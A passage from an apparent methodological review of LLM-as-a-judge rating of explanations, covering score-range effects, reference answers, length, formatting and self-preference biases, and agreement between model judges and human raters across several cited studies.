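The reference answers had a larger effect. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen models tended to give the answer under review a similar score. A reference scored 5 did not have this effect, and ratings made with it agreed best, or nearly best, with people's ratings. It still changed more than a third of the ratings, but not all of those changes are bias, since the judge can learn something about what a 5 requires from a good example.

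Anyone who adds a single scored example to a prompt for rating explanations should therefore choose one that deserves a 5. For the server report, that could be explanation B. The prompt should also say that an explanation with different wording or a different supported cause can earn a 5. Otherwise, the judge may rate similarity to the example instead of support. Xu and colleagues reduced position bias with two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale. That does not contradict this result, because Li, Dou and colleagues tested only one reference at a time.

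### Shifting the scale

A five-level scale can be numbered from 0 to 4 or from 3 to 7 without changing what the levels mean. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested four such ranges on the SummEval summaries, using prompts from G-Eval. The table shows the Spearman correlation between model and human ratings of how consistent each summary is with its article.

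| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 | 0.487 | 0.431 | 0.484 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.392 | 0.479 | 0.435 | 0.414 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.443 | 0.417 | 0.176 | 0.204 |

The usual 1 to 5 range was best for two judges and close to the best for the third. The largest model did very badly on the two unfamiliar ranges, so its size did not make it robust to a change of range. These judges gave each rating as a single whole number, and probability-weighted ratings might vary less.

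Fujinuma also found that models from the same family tend to share favourite numbers. On the 2 to 6 scale, for example, two Llama models both overused 4 when rating coherence. Contrastive decoding exploits this by subtracting a smaller relative's log-probabilities from the judge's:

> log p(judge) − λ × log p(smaller model)

With a 3-billion-parameter assistant, Qwen2.5 14B's correlation for consistency on the 1 to 5 scale rose from 0.417 to 0.481, while Qwen2.5 7B's fell slightly, from 0.479 to 0.474. The assistant has to be a poor judge, because the subtraction also removes what both models get right. When Fujinuma used the 7B model as the assistant for the 14B model, the correlation for coherence on the same scale dropped from 0.468 to 0.282.

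Larger and newer models can also stick to familiar numbers. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini score its own answers on 13 numerical ranges, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 7.0, equivalent to 80 on a 100-point scale, in 58.5% of cases. But on a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases.

Across the 12 other ranges in the main test, 14.2% of scores differed from the 0 to 5 score by more than 10 points out of 100. Some of these differences are ordinary variation between reruns, and unusual ranges raise the average. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chatbot requests, the share was 6.2% for a 0 to 10 scale and 28.8% for a scale from 0.74 to 1.48. The share was higher for tasks that call for judgement (19.9%) than for tasks with a checkable answer (11.8%).

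The researchers compared 17 judges on the 0.74 to 1.48 scale. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama 3.1 8B.

On mathematics problems scored from 6.2 to 7.2, telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer cut the share of large differences from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "excellent" is harder to define there. Listing the permitted scores helped less in both cases. These results are another reason to describe what earns a 5 when a judge rates explanations.

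### Choosing a scale length

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items on every scale, with fractions allowed. The researchers compared the average human score with the average model score, using a form of the intraclass correlation that also drops when one group's scores are higher overall.

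| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxic language | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Chatbot answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0 to 5 scale performed best overall and on four of the six kinds of item. Its lead over the 0 to 100 scale was small, and the results for each kind are rough because each has only 25 items. The 0 to 10 scale performed worst overall but best on MT-Bench.

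Part of the difference may come from the human raters, who also used all three scales. The six men agreed with one another less on the 0 to 10 scale (0.836) than on the 0 to 5 scale (0.904), while the six women were equally consistent on both. A lower figure for the 0 to 10 scale therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models handle that scale badly.

Other comparisons found no single best range. Liu, James and colleagues found that the best range varied across combinations of judge and dataset. Sato and colleagues compared 1 to 5, 0 to 9 and 1 to 100. For English to German translations, Gemma did best on 1 to 100, while Llama and Qwen did best on 0 to 9. For grammar corrections, Gemma and Llama did best on 1 to 5.

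None of these studies rated explanations for support. A scale from 1 to 5 is still a sensible default, since it did well for rating consistency with an article and is short enough to describe every level. Weighting separates explanations that would otherwise tie, which removes much of the reason for a longer scale. Someone with human ratings of similar explanations can test a second range, but should then keep to one range for the whole project, because the same model's ratings can vary with the scale. When Li, Zhao and colleagues compared ratings of MT-Bench answers by the same model on three scales, the average intraclass correlation was only 0.740, even after conversion to a common scale.

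## Bias towards long, fluent and machine-written explanations

Zheng and colleagues define verbosity bias as a preference for longer answers even when they are less clear or accurate than shorter ones. To test for it, researchers have to change a text's length and keep its content the same. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, give a formal version of this condition. If T is an edit that preserves the facts and logic of a text x, an unbiased judge satisfies:

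> average score of T(x) = average score of x

Whether the condition is fair depends on the criterion. An explanation that repeats itself may deserve a lower rating for clarity, but the repetition adds no new claims, so the rating for support should stay the same.

### The repetition test and length-controlled win rates

Zheng and colleagues took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list in front of the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), while GPT-4 did so in only two. All three judges called a tie when both answers were identical.

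The best-known correction for length bias comes from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). In AlpacaEval, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The chatbot's win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers its answer. The baseline scores 50% against itself by definition. Telling it to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%.

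To remove the effect of length, they fitted this model to the judge's preferences:

> win probability = logistic(chatbot + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction)

The first term is the chatbot's general strength and the last is the difficulty of the instruction. φ measures how much the judge rewards length, and tanh makes each further increase in length count for less. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Suppose a chatbot is as good as the baseline but writes answers one standard deviation longer, and φ is 0.6. The length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46, which raises the win rate from 50% to 61%.

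With this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, ordinary and detailed versions. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite statistically significant.

The regression cannot distinguish padding from useful detail, and a request for more detail produces some of both. A developer could also exploit it by truncating a chatbot's bad answers, because the regression would attribute their low scores to length and discount them. Dubois and colleagues limit this by adding a penalty that keeps the length coefficient φ small.

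### Length bias in more recent judges

In *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies*, Soumik (2026) had five judges compare each of 50 answers with a version that was about 2.8 times as long and meant to be equally good. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Bias towards the longer answer |
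|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.28, so Claude's apparent preference for short answers may be due to chance. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. All five judges preferred the complete answer in at least 88% of these pairs, so a judge that ignores padding can still prefer complete answers.

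*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compares their length bias with people's. GPT-4o mini favoured longer answers 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while Qwen2.5 7B favoured them 1.9 points less. When people called a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. This ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

Both experiments used pairs, but Xu, Li and colleagues measured ratings, which are closer to how judges usually score explanations. They collected answers to 4,500 questions, had a language model make each answer slightly wordier or shorter, and asked seven judges to rate every version separately from 1 to 10. They report results by type of edit for Llama 3.1 8B, whose average rating rose from 5.84 to 6.00 for the wordier answers and fell to 5.24 for the shortened ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, these changes would be about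 +0.07 and −0.27, so this judge penalised shortening much more than it rewarded added words.

Graduate students compared 250 of the edited answers with the originals and rated their overall quality at 2.94 on average, where 3 means equally good. But the paper gives no separate figures for lengthened and shortened answers, so some shortened answers may have lost something important. The judges were also shown no evidence and rated general quality rather than support.

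*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports a similar problem in search, where a judge rates how relevant a passage is to a query. The ratings depended on the passage's length even when its meaning stayed the same, and depended strongly on whether the passage repeated the query's words. If support ratings work the same way, an explanation that copies phrases from the evidence could score higher than an equally well-supported paraphrase.

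### Why a correlation between length and score proves little

If longer explanations get higher ratings, the correlation alone does not show that the judge is biased, because the longer explanations may be better.

A weak correlation doesn't rule out bias either. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) concludes that length had a limited effect on its judge, partly because length and score correlated at no more than 0.15. But suppose short explanations deserve a 4 on average and long ones deserve a 3 because they contain more unsupported claims. A judge that adds a point to long explanations would give both groups an average of 4, and the correlation between length and score would be zero.

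Using human ratings as the baseline, as *PRIMEAPE* does, solves part of this problem. If the judge prefers longer texts more strongly than people rating the same texts do, the quality of those texts can't explain the difference, unless people overlooked it. But people also reward length, which is why AlpacaEval's developers at first left it uncorrected. That is defensible if the aim is to predict which answer people will like. A rating of support, however, should depend on the evidence, so a person who gives a higher rating for length alone is making the same mistake as the judge.

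Judges may have learned their preference for length from people. *Penalizing Length* (2025) cites earlier work on reward models, which learn from human choices and then help train chatbots. That work found that reward models favored length so strongly that rewarding length alone reproduced much of the improvement from training.

### What an added sentence can do

In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) divide what judges reward into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and does not depend on length, and the amount of information, which usually grows with length. They found that length affects verdicts through the amount of information.

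That matters for explanations because an added sentence might supply a reason that the reader needs, or it might make a claim that the evidence does not support. Explanation A in the server example is explanation B plus one unsupported claim about the backups. A judge that rewards extra information could therefore rate A above B because of the claim that should lower A's rating.

Whether a longer explanation deserves a higher rating also depends on the criterion. A short explanation can earn a 5 for support even if it omits some of the reasons, but its rating for completeness should rise when someone adds a missing reason.

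### A test with three versions

A test of length bias in explanations needs to separate the effect of extra words from the effect of extra claims. It can do this by comparing three versions of the same explanation, two of them equally long. The server report mentions only the full disk, the restart and the disabled backups.

| Version | Explanation | Words | Deserved rating for support |
|---|---|---|---|
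| Short | "The full disk caused the restart." | 6 | 5 |
| Repetition | "The full disk caused the restart. In other words, the server restarted because its disk was full, and it was this full disk that led to the restart." | 28 | 5 |
| Unsupported detail | "The full disk caused the restart. The disk had filled with log files, because a cleanup script that normally deletes them every night had stopped running on Monday." | 28 | 3 |

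The judge scores each version in a separate request with the same prompt and evidence. If S, R and U are the average scores of the short, repetitive and unsupported versions, then:

> U − S = (R − S) + (U − R)

R − S is the effect of length and should be 0. U − R is the effect of the unsupported claims at equal length and should be about −2. Three hypothetical judges show why the test needs all three versions.

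| | S | R | U | R − S | U − R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Judge 2 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 3.2 | +0.4 | −1.4 |
| Judge 3 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 0.0 | +0.4 |

Judge 2 gives higher scores to longer explanations but still lowers its score for unsupported claims. Comparing only its scores for the short and unsupported versions would show a drop of 1.0, which understates that penalty. Judge 3 would pass the repetition test, but it is the worst of the three at rating how well claims are supported, because it gives its highest score to the version with invented details.

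A test for length bias needs more than one explanation, because the judge may react to a particular phrase. If the difference in score between two versions has a standard deviation of 0.5 across explanations, the average difference over 100 explanations has a 95% margin of error of about 0.1. A language model can draft the padded versions, but a person should check that the repetitive one adds no claims. Probability-weighted scores can reveal a shift too small to change the most likely rating, but they do not remove the bias.

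Another check is to change the evidence while keeping the explanation the same. If the report also included the facts that the nightly cleanup script had stopped on Monday and that log files had filled the disk, the third version would deserve a 5, so its score should rise by about two points. Length and style cannot explain a difference between two ratings of the same text, so this check directly measures how much the judge uses the evidence.

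### Adjusting ratings for length

Researchers have also applied length control to pointwise scores. The usual adjustment is:

> adjusted score = score − slope × (length − reference length)

*NoeVera* (2026), which compares AI systems on open-ended tasks, estimates the slope from the systems' responses, using the logarithm of length. The adjustment changed scores by less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and did not change any rankings. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) estimates the slope by comparing each model's average score and length at several levels of verbosity. An answer with a safety-critical error keeps a score of zero whatever its length.

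Comparing versions from the same model removes differences in ability between models, but a more verbose answer may still contain more information. If longer explanations tend to contain more unsupported claims, the slope may be negative, and the formula would then raise their scores and undo a deserved penalty. The difference R − S from the three-version test gives a safer slope because the repetitive version adds only words. Hu and colleagues avoid estimating a slope by comparing answers of similar length. Setting the same word limit for all explanations has much the same effect.

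### Tone, citations and formatting

Xu, Li and colleagues also changed the tone of the answers and added citations or notes. The table shows how much Llama 3.1 8B's average rating changed on the ten-point scale.

| Favourable change | Effect | Unfavourable change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly vocabulary | +0.17 | Emotional language | −0.07 |
| A plausible-looking academic citation | +0.02 | "Citation needed" tags and a note that no cited source supports the claims | −0.79 |
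| A note that the answer was carefully revised | +0.77 | A note that it is raw AI output nobody has reviewed | −0.57 |
| A note that most reviewers liked it | −0.46 | A note that most reviewers did not | −1.56 |
| The label "GPT-4" | +0.01 | The label "GPT-2" | −0.38 |

Citations barely raised ratings on average, though they raised them by 0.21 on questions about medical research. The favourable review note lowered ratings, perhaps because the judge treated it as irrelevant or manipulative. Other judges showed the same general pattern. The unfavourable changes, which included shorter text and remarks about the author, lowered ratings by an average of 0.36 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3 14B.

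Some of these reactions could be reasonable, since a reader who cannot check an answer has some reason to trust it less after learning that reviewers disliked it. But when people rated answers with and without several of these notes, their ratings hardly changed. A judge of support also has the evidence, so it doesn't need anyone's opinion of the explanation. Whoever prepares the explanations can delete remarks about how carefully they were written or reviewed. References to a passage in the supplied evidence should stay, because they help the judge check the claim.

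Telling GPT-4.1 in the prompt to be very strict reduced its average penalty for unfavourable changes from 0.75 to 0.36 when it rated without written reasoning. Reasoning before the rating did not reduce the penalty.

In three open models, the researchers also found directions in the judge's internal activity that separated edited answers from the originals. Adding such a direction while the judge read an unedited answer reproduced the biased rating, and subtracting it while the judge read an edited answer moved the rating most of the way back to the original answer's. Random changes of the same size had much less effect. The method needs access to the model's internal activity, and the researchers present it as a way to study the bias rather than a finished correction.

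Formatting can matter more than length. Soumik compared plain prose with the same content in Markdown, with headings, bold type and lists. Four of the five judges had a bias towards Markdown of 0.40 to 0.76, while GPT-4o's was only 0.10. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, and the four biased judges chose it in 73% to 97% of cases. These were pairwise comparisons, so the effect on ratings may be smaller. Converting every explanation to plain text before rating takes almost no effort.

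### GPT-4's ratings of human and GPT-3.5 summaries

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to give higher ratings to its own text or to text from a related model. Liu and colleagues looked for it in the paper that introduced G-Eval, using an existing collection of summaries of the same news articles by freelance writers and GPT-3.5. People had already compared these summaries, so Liu and colleagues divided them into three groups: those where people preferred the human summary, those where they preferred the GPT-3.5 summary, and those where they found the two equally good. GPT-4 then scored all the summaries with G-Eval.

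GPT-3.5's summaries scored higher on average in every group, even the one where people preferred the human summaries. The gaps were small, since all the averages were between 3.75 and 4.

Liu and colleagues offer two possible reasons. One is that good summaries are hard to compare, and the people who compared these barely agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07). The other is that the model may apply the same criteria when it writes summaries and when it judges them.

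The low agreement makes the human verdicts a weaker standard for checking GPT-4's scores. If people chose almost at random, the three groups may have contained much the same mix of summaries, and GPT-4's scores did not necessarily conflict with a real difference in quality. But random human choices do not explain why GPT-4 favoured GPT-3.5 every time. GPT-3.5's summaries may have been better, or GPT-4 may have been biased towards their style. The experiment did not include a judge from an unrelated model family, which would have helped to separate these possibilities. Liu and colleagues call their study preliminary and warn that a model trained on such scores could shift towards the kind of text the judge rates highly.

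### Recognition and familiarity

Zheng and colleagues found equally unclear evidence that models favour their own answers when judging. GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a 25% higher win rate. But GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the judges also favoured some other models.

Later researchers proposed two mechanisms. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that judges with a stronger preference for their own text were also better at recognising it. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) connected the preference to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. On this account, a judge favours text it can easily predict, whoever wrote it. It could therefore also give higher ratings to fluent human explanations and lower ratings to accurate but unusually worded ones.

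Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that self-preference was related to self-recognition and text length, and less strongly to perplexity. Because of the link with length, some apparent self-preference may be verbosity bias if the judge also tends to write long answers.

### How much self-preference is deserved

A judge that prefers its own explanations may be right, because a strong model often writes better explanations than a weak one. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models rated selections made by models, including their own. Kimi K2.6 showed the largest gap in favour of its own selections, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the analysis adjusted for quality and differences between judges, no significant self-preference remained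 on any criterion.

Researchers use several methods to separate a judge's bias towards its own text from preference that the text deserves. *Beyond the Surface: Measuring Self-Preference in LLM Judgments* (2025) subtracts a trusted reference score from the score the judge gives its own text. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) takes questions that the judge answered wrongly and compares how often it votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. If those rates are 40% and 35%, only the 5-point difference counts as self-preference, because the other 35 points reflect how hard the questions are to judge.

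Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains no commas. They took the criteria that an answer fails and calculated:

> ratio = share wrongly passed for the judge's own answers / share wrongly passed for unrelated models' answers

On a test of instruction following, the ratio was above 1 for 11 of 12 judges, but the excess was statistically clear for only two. On programming problems, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5. It can be that large when both rates are low, and GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall. GPT-5 also tends to fail only on hard problems, so the researchers grouped the problems by difficulty. The ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups.

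Even with this control, GPT-5 may be repeating its own mistakes rather than favouring its own programs. The researchers measured difficulty by the average accuracy of all the judges, which doesn't identify the problems that are hard for GPT-5 in particular. If GPT-5 overlooks an error when it writes a program, it may well overlook the same error when it checks the program. Similarly, a model that wrongly infers from the server report that the missing backups filled the disk may write explanation A and later give it a high score because it still seems well supported.

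Two of their results are encouraging for ratings of support. Self-preference was much weaker when judges scored one answer at a time than when they compared two, although that comparison included only open models. It was also weaker for criteria about accuracy than for criteria about communication on a set of medical conversations. On the same conversations, GPT-5 still gave its own answers a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100, measured against the majority verdict of five other judges. Using judges from several families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

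Anyone comparing explanations from two models can estimate the bias by having each model rate both sets. Suppose models P and Q give these average ratings.

| Judge | Explanations by P | Explanations by Q | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.4 | 4.0 | +0.4 |
| Q | 4.0 | 3.8 | +0.2 |

Judge P's difference is the true gap in quality plus P's self-preference. Judge Q's difference is the same gap minus Q's self-preference. Subtracting Q's difference from P's cancels the gap in quality and any general severity of either judge, leaving 0.2 as the sum of the two self-preferences. The calculation assumes that P and Q otherwise apply the same criteria, so any difference in their criteria would also affect the result. The table has no matching human judge for explanations written by people, and the simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different family than the model whose explanations are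 compared with the human ones.

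## How well judges agree with people about explanations

LLM judges agree with people about explanations almost perfectly in some studies and no better than chance in others. Agreement is usually highest when the question has a definite answer, especially if the prompt includes it, and lowest when the human raters disagree with each other.

### Checking a text against its source

Judging whether an article backs a summary, or whether a supplied fact backs a chat reply, is close to rating support. Liu and colleagues tested G-Eval on both tasks. QAGS contains news summaries that people judged for consistency with their articles. Topical-Chat contains chat replies that people rated for groundedness, among other criteria. The table shows Spearman correlations with these human judgments. UniEval is a smaller model that evaluates a text by answering questions about it.

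| Method | QAGS, CNN/Daily Mail | QAGS, XSum | QAGS, average | Topical-Chat, groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Eval with GPT-4 | 0.685 | 0.537 | 0.611 | 0.551 |
| G-Eval with GPT-3.5 | 0.516 | 0.406 | 0.461 | 0.567 |
| UniEval | 0.662 | 0.488 | 0.575 | 0.453 |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.324 | −0.011 | 0.156 | 0.327 |

The XSum summaries rephrase their articles much more than the CNN/Daily Mail summaries do. Word overlap is useless for judging them, and GPT-4 also judges them less well. Explanations rarely repeat their evidence word for word, so the XSum figure is probably the better guide to how well GPT-4 judges explanations. The QAGS figures probably don't come from 1 to 5 ratings, because the hallucination prompt that Liu and colleagues printed calls for a yes-or-no answer.

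Explanations are also harder to check than summaries. A summary mostly repeats facts, while an explanation claims that one thing caused another.

### Two, three and seven levels

*ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of a language model as a judge of explanations. It used 300 explanations written by people, 100 from each of three collections. The collections cover why one sentence follows from or contradicts another, why a political claim is true or false, and why a post is implicitly hateful.

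Crowd workers rated these explanations so inconsistently (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.139) that the researchers trained seven graduate students instead. To qualify, a student had to answer at least nine of ten test questions correctly. Three students then rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity, and their agreement was much higher (alpha of 0.721). The judge was a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and its score was the average of three answers.

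Across the three collections and two criteria, the judge's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.636 to 0.888 with the students' ratings, and a Spearman correlation of 0.502 to 0.849. Agreement was weaker for the explanations of hateful posts. Many of those had human scores between 4 and 7, which left smaller differences for the judge to detect.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the judge matches people better on coarse scales than on fine ones. They made the coarse scales by grouping the same 1 to 7 ratings into two or three levels afterwards, not by asking the judge to use a shorter scale. The table shows weighted F1, an accuracy-like score from 0 to 1, averaged over the six combinations of collection and criterion. The baseline always picks the most common level.

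| Levels | Judge | Baseline | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.937 | 0.830 | 0.107 |
| Three | 0.805 | 0.632 | 0.173 |
| Seven | 0.503 | 0.265 | 0.238 |

The score with two levels is high largely because most explanations were good, so a constant guess is usually right. On the hateful posts, the judge did no better than the baseline with two levels. Its gain over the baseline was largest with seven. Relative to the room for improvement, though, the gain was larger with fewer levels. The judge closed 63% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score with two levels, 47% with three and 32% with seven.

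F1 also counts a rating that is off by one level as simply wrong. With seven levels, the root mean square error was between 0.66 and 0.99 points, so most wrong ratings were probably off by one point. These results give no reason to ask a judge for fewer than five levels. Someone who needs a yes-or-no decision can group the ratings afterwards, as Huang and colleagues did.

The researchers also tried adding the most similar explanation, with its human scores, to the prompt. On the seven-level scale, F1 for informativeness fell in all three collections, by up to 0.17, while F1 for clarity stayed the same or rose slightly. The judge may have copied the example's scores. That would fit Li, Dou and colleagues' finding that a scored reference answer shifts ratings towards its own score.

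When the judge and the trained students compared explanations in pairs, neither was consistently better at picking the one with the higher original rating, and even the students did not fully reproduce the original ratings. The students' F1 was 4.6 percentage points higher than the judge's for informativeness and 3.1 points lower for clarity.

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and neither criterion measures support.

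### Similar averages and different ratings

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, studied explanations of a small neural network that distinguishes two species of iris using four measurements of the flower. Some explanations came from LIME, a method that estimates how much each measurement contributed to the network's answer. Others showed similar flowers from the training data. A third condition had no explanation.

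The raters were 38 people, mostly researchers and students. They saw six flowers in each condition and rated five statements from 1 to 5, including one about whether they trusted the explanation. GPT-4o and Mistral 7B each answered the same questions 38 times, in whole numbers. The table shows the number of statements on which each model's average rating differed significantly from the human average.

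| Judge | LIME | Similar flowers | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are not ready to replace people. The table supports that, but its zeros are not evidence of good agreement, because the researchers compared only group averages. If people rate two explanations 2 and 4 and a judge rates them 4 and 2, both averages are 3, even though the judge ranked them in the opposite order. The results therefore do not show whether GPT-4o and the participants agreed about any particular LIME explanation.

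The results describe one model's response to one prompt, because 38 runs of the same model are not 38 independent raters. The F statistic, which compares the variation between the three conditions with the variation within them, was above 5,000 for GPT-4o on every statement and below 30 for people. This suggests that GPT-4o gave nearly the same answers in every run.

For explanations of recommendations, too, judges agree with people more closely on averages than on individual ratings. Wardatzky and colleagues had people rate 100 explanations of film recommendations, 20 from each of five prompts. Both people and judges had to imagine being a user choosing a film. For four of the prompts, the average human and judge ratings differed by at most 0.09 points. The fifth prompt produced very short explanations, which people rated 0.51 points higher on average than the judges did.

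The judges agreed only moderately with people on individual explanations. Of the 14 judges, Grok 4.1 Fast agreed with people most closely, with an average alpha of 0.446 and a Kendall's tau of 0.409. Larger models tended to match people better than small ones, and Wardatzky and colleagues recommend judges with at least 120 billion parameters. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer also gave higher ratings on average.

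The judges agreed much more on how to rank the explanations than on what scores to give them. Their average pairwise tau was 0.662, but alpha across all of them never reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. This fits Sunkavalli's essay study, in which judges had similar correlations with human scores but differed greatly in how harshly they scored.

Agreement also depended on the criterion. Judges and people disagreed most about scrutability, the statement that an explanation would help the user notice a wrong recommendation. People gave it an average of 3.78, their highest for any of the six criteria. The judges' average was below 3, though over a wider set of explanations. People who rated an explanation highly on other criteria usually did so on scrutability too, whereas the judges treated scrutability as separate from the other criteria. People's overall impression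 of an explanation may have influenced their scrutability ratings, or they may have understood the statement differently from the judges.

Agreement with people does not make a rating correct. These ratings measure how convincing an explanation is, and a convincing explanation can lack any support. The participants' favourite explanations came from a prompt that contained nothing about the user's tastes or how the recommender had chosen the film, and the model that wrote them tended to invent a viewing history or a favourite genre. The judges ranked these explanations second of five. Participants and judges both ranked the short explanations last, although those were based on the recommender's actual path to the film. The judge prompt listed three films the user had watched but not that path, so a judge could not have checked most of the claims.

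### Explanations that almost everyone accepts

In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026) asked 12 people with a software background to assess explanations of why a program failed a test. GPT-5 mini had written three explanations for each of eight bugs. The participants read a short description of the real cause, then passed or failed each of the 24 explanations on four criteria. Three judge models labelled the same explanations 12 times each.

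The table compares the judges with a rule that passes every explanation. That rule's accuracy is the share of human labels that were passes.

| Criterion | Average accuracy of the three judges | Accuracy of passing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 86.2% | 91.0% |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 74.3% | 78.1% |
| Suggests usable next steps | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| Is brief | 57.9% | 58.3% |

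The simple rule did better than the average judge on all four criteria, although Porbeck and colleagues conclude that the judges are a reliable proxy for people on everything except brevity. Of the 12 combinations of judge and criterion, only GPT-5 mini on brevity did better than the rule, with 58.7%. Grok 4.1 Fast matched the rule on next steps because it passed every explanation. Kappa, calculated from the published shares, is between about −0.02 and 0.16 in every case, so the judges agreed with individual participants little more than they would have by chance.

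That doesn't prove that the judges were bad, because the test included almost no bad explanations for them to detect. Porbeck and colleagues also report the average share of participants who gave the more common verdict on an explanation. For every criterion except brevity, this share equals the overall pass share, which is possible only if at least half of the participants passed each explanation. So a majority never rejected any of the 24 explanations for its account of the problem, its causal chain or its next steps, and no judge could have shown that it recognises an explanation that is bad in those ways.

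For brevity, by contrast, people failed 42% of the explanations, while the judges failed only about 10%. The 12 participants also found brevity the hardest criterion to label, and they were not unanimous on any explanation.

A separate experiment gives some evidence that the judges' verdicts reflect the quality of explanations. The researchers combined the four verdicts with two automatic checks into a score from 0 to 6, then gave the explanations to models that tried to fix the bugs. When explanations drew on three kinds of debugging information, DeepSeek-V3.2 fixed the bug in 89% of attempts with the highest-scoring quarter of explanations and 34% with the lowest-scoring quarter. The figures were 71% and 38% for Grok, and 58% and 35% for GPT-5 mini. However, some bugs are easier both to explain and to fix, so explanation quality may account for only part of the difference.

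High raw agreement means more when people reject a fair number of explanations. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), three judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on 60 explanations that language models had written for their forecasts. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the human majority on 91.7% of them and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 93.3%. Raw agreement was only slightly higher than for next steps in the software study, but kappa was 0.81 to 0.84. Together, the agreement and kappa values imply that roughly a third of the explanations received the less common label. The five human raters also mostly agreed with one another, splitting three to two on only three of the 60 explanations.

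### Expertise and reference answers

The weakest results with expert raters come from law. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used two automatic methods to pick out the fragments of a case that most influenced the prediction. For comparison, a legal expert also chose passages from the same ten cases.

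A second expert read each of the 30 resulting sets of fragments without the rest of the case. The expert decided whether the fragments supported the conclusion that a violation had occurred, and whether they were sufficient to reach it. Three open models answered the same two questions, with and without examples of the expert's assessments of other cases. The table shows the models' agreement with the expert, measured by Cohen's kappa.

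| Judge | Support, no examples | Support, with examples | Sufficiency, no examples | Sufficiency, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.23 | 0.15 | −0.03 | 0.20 |

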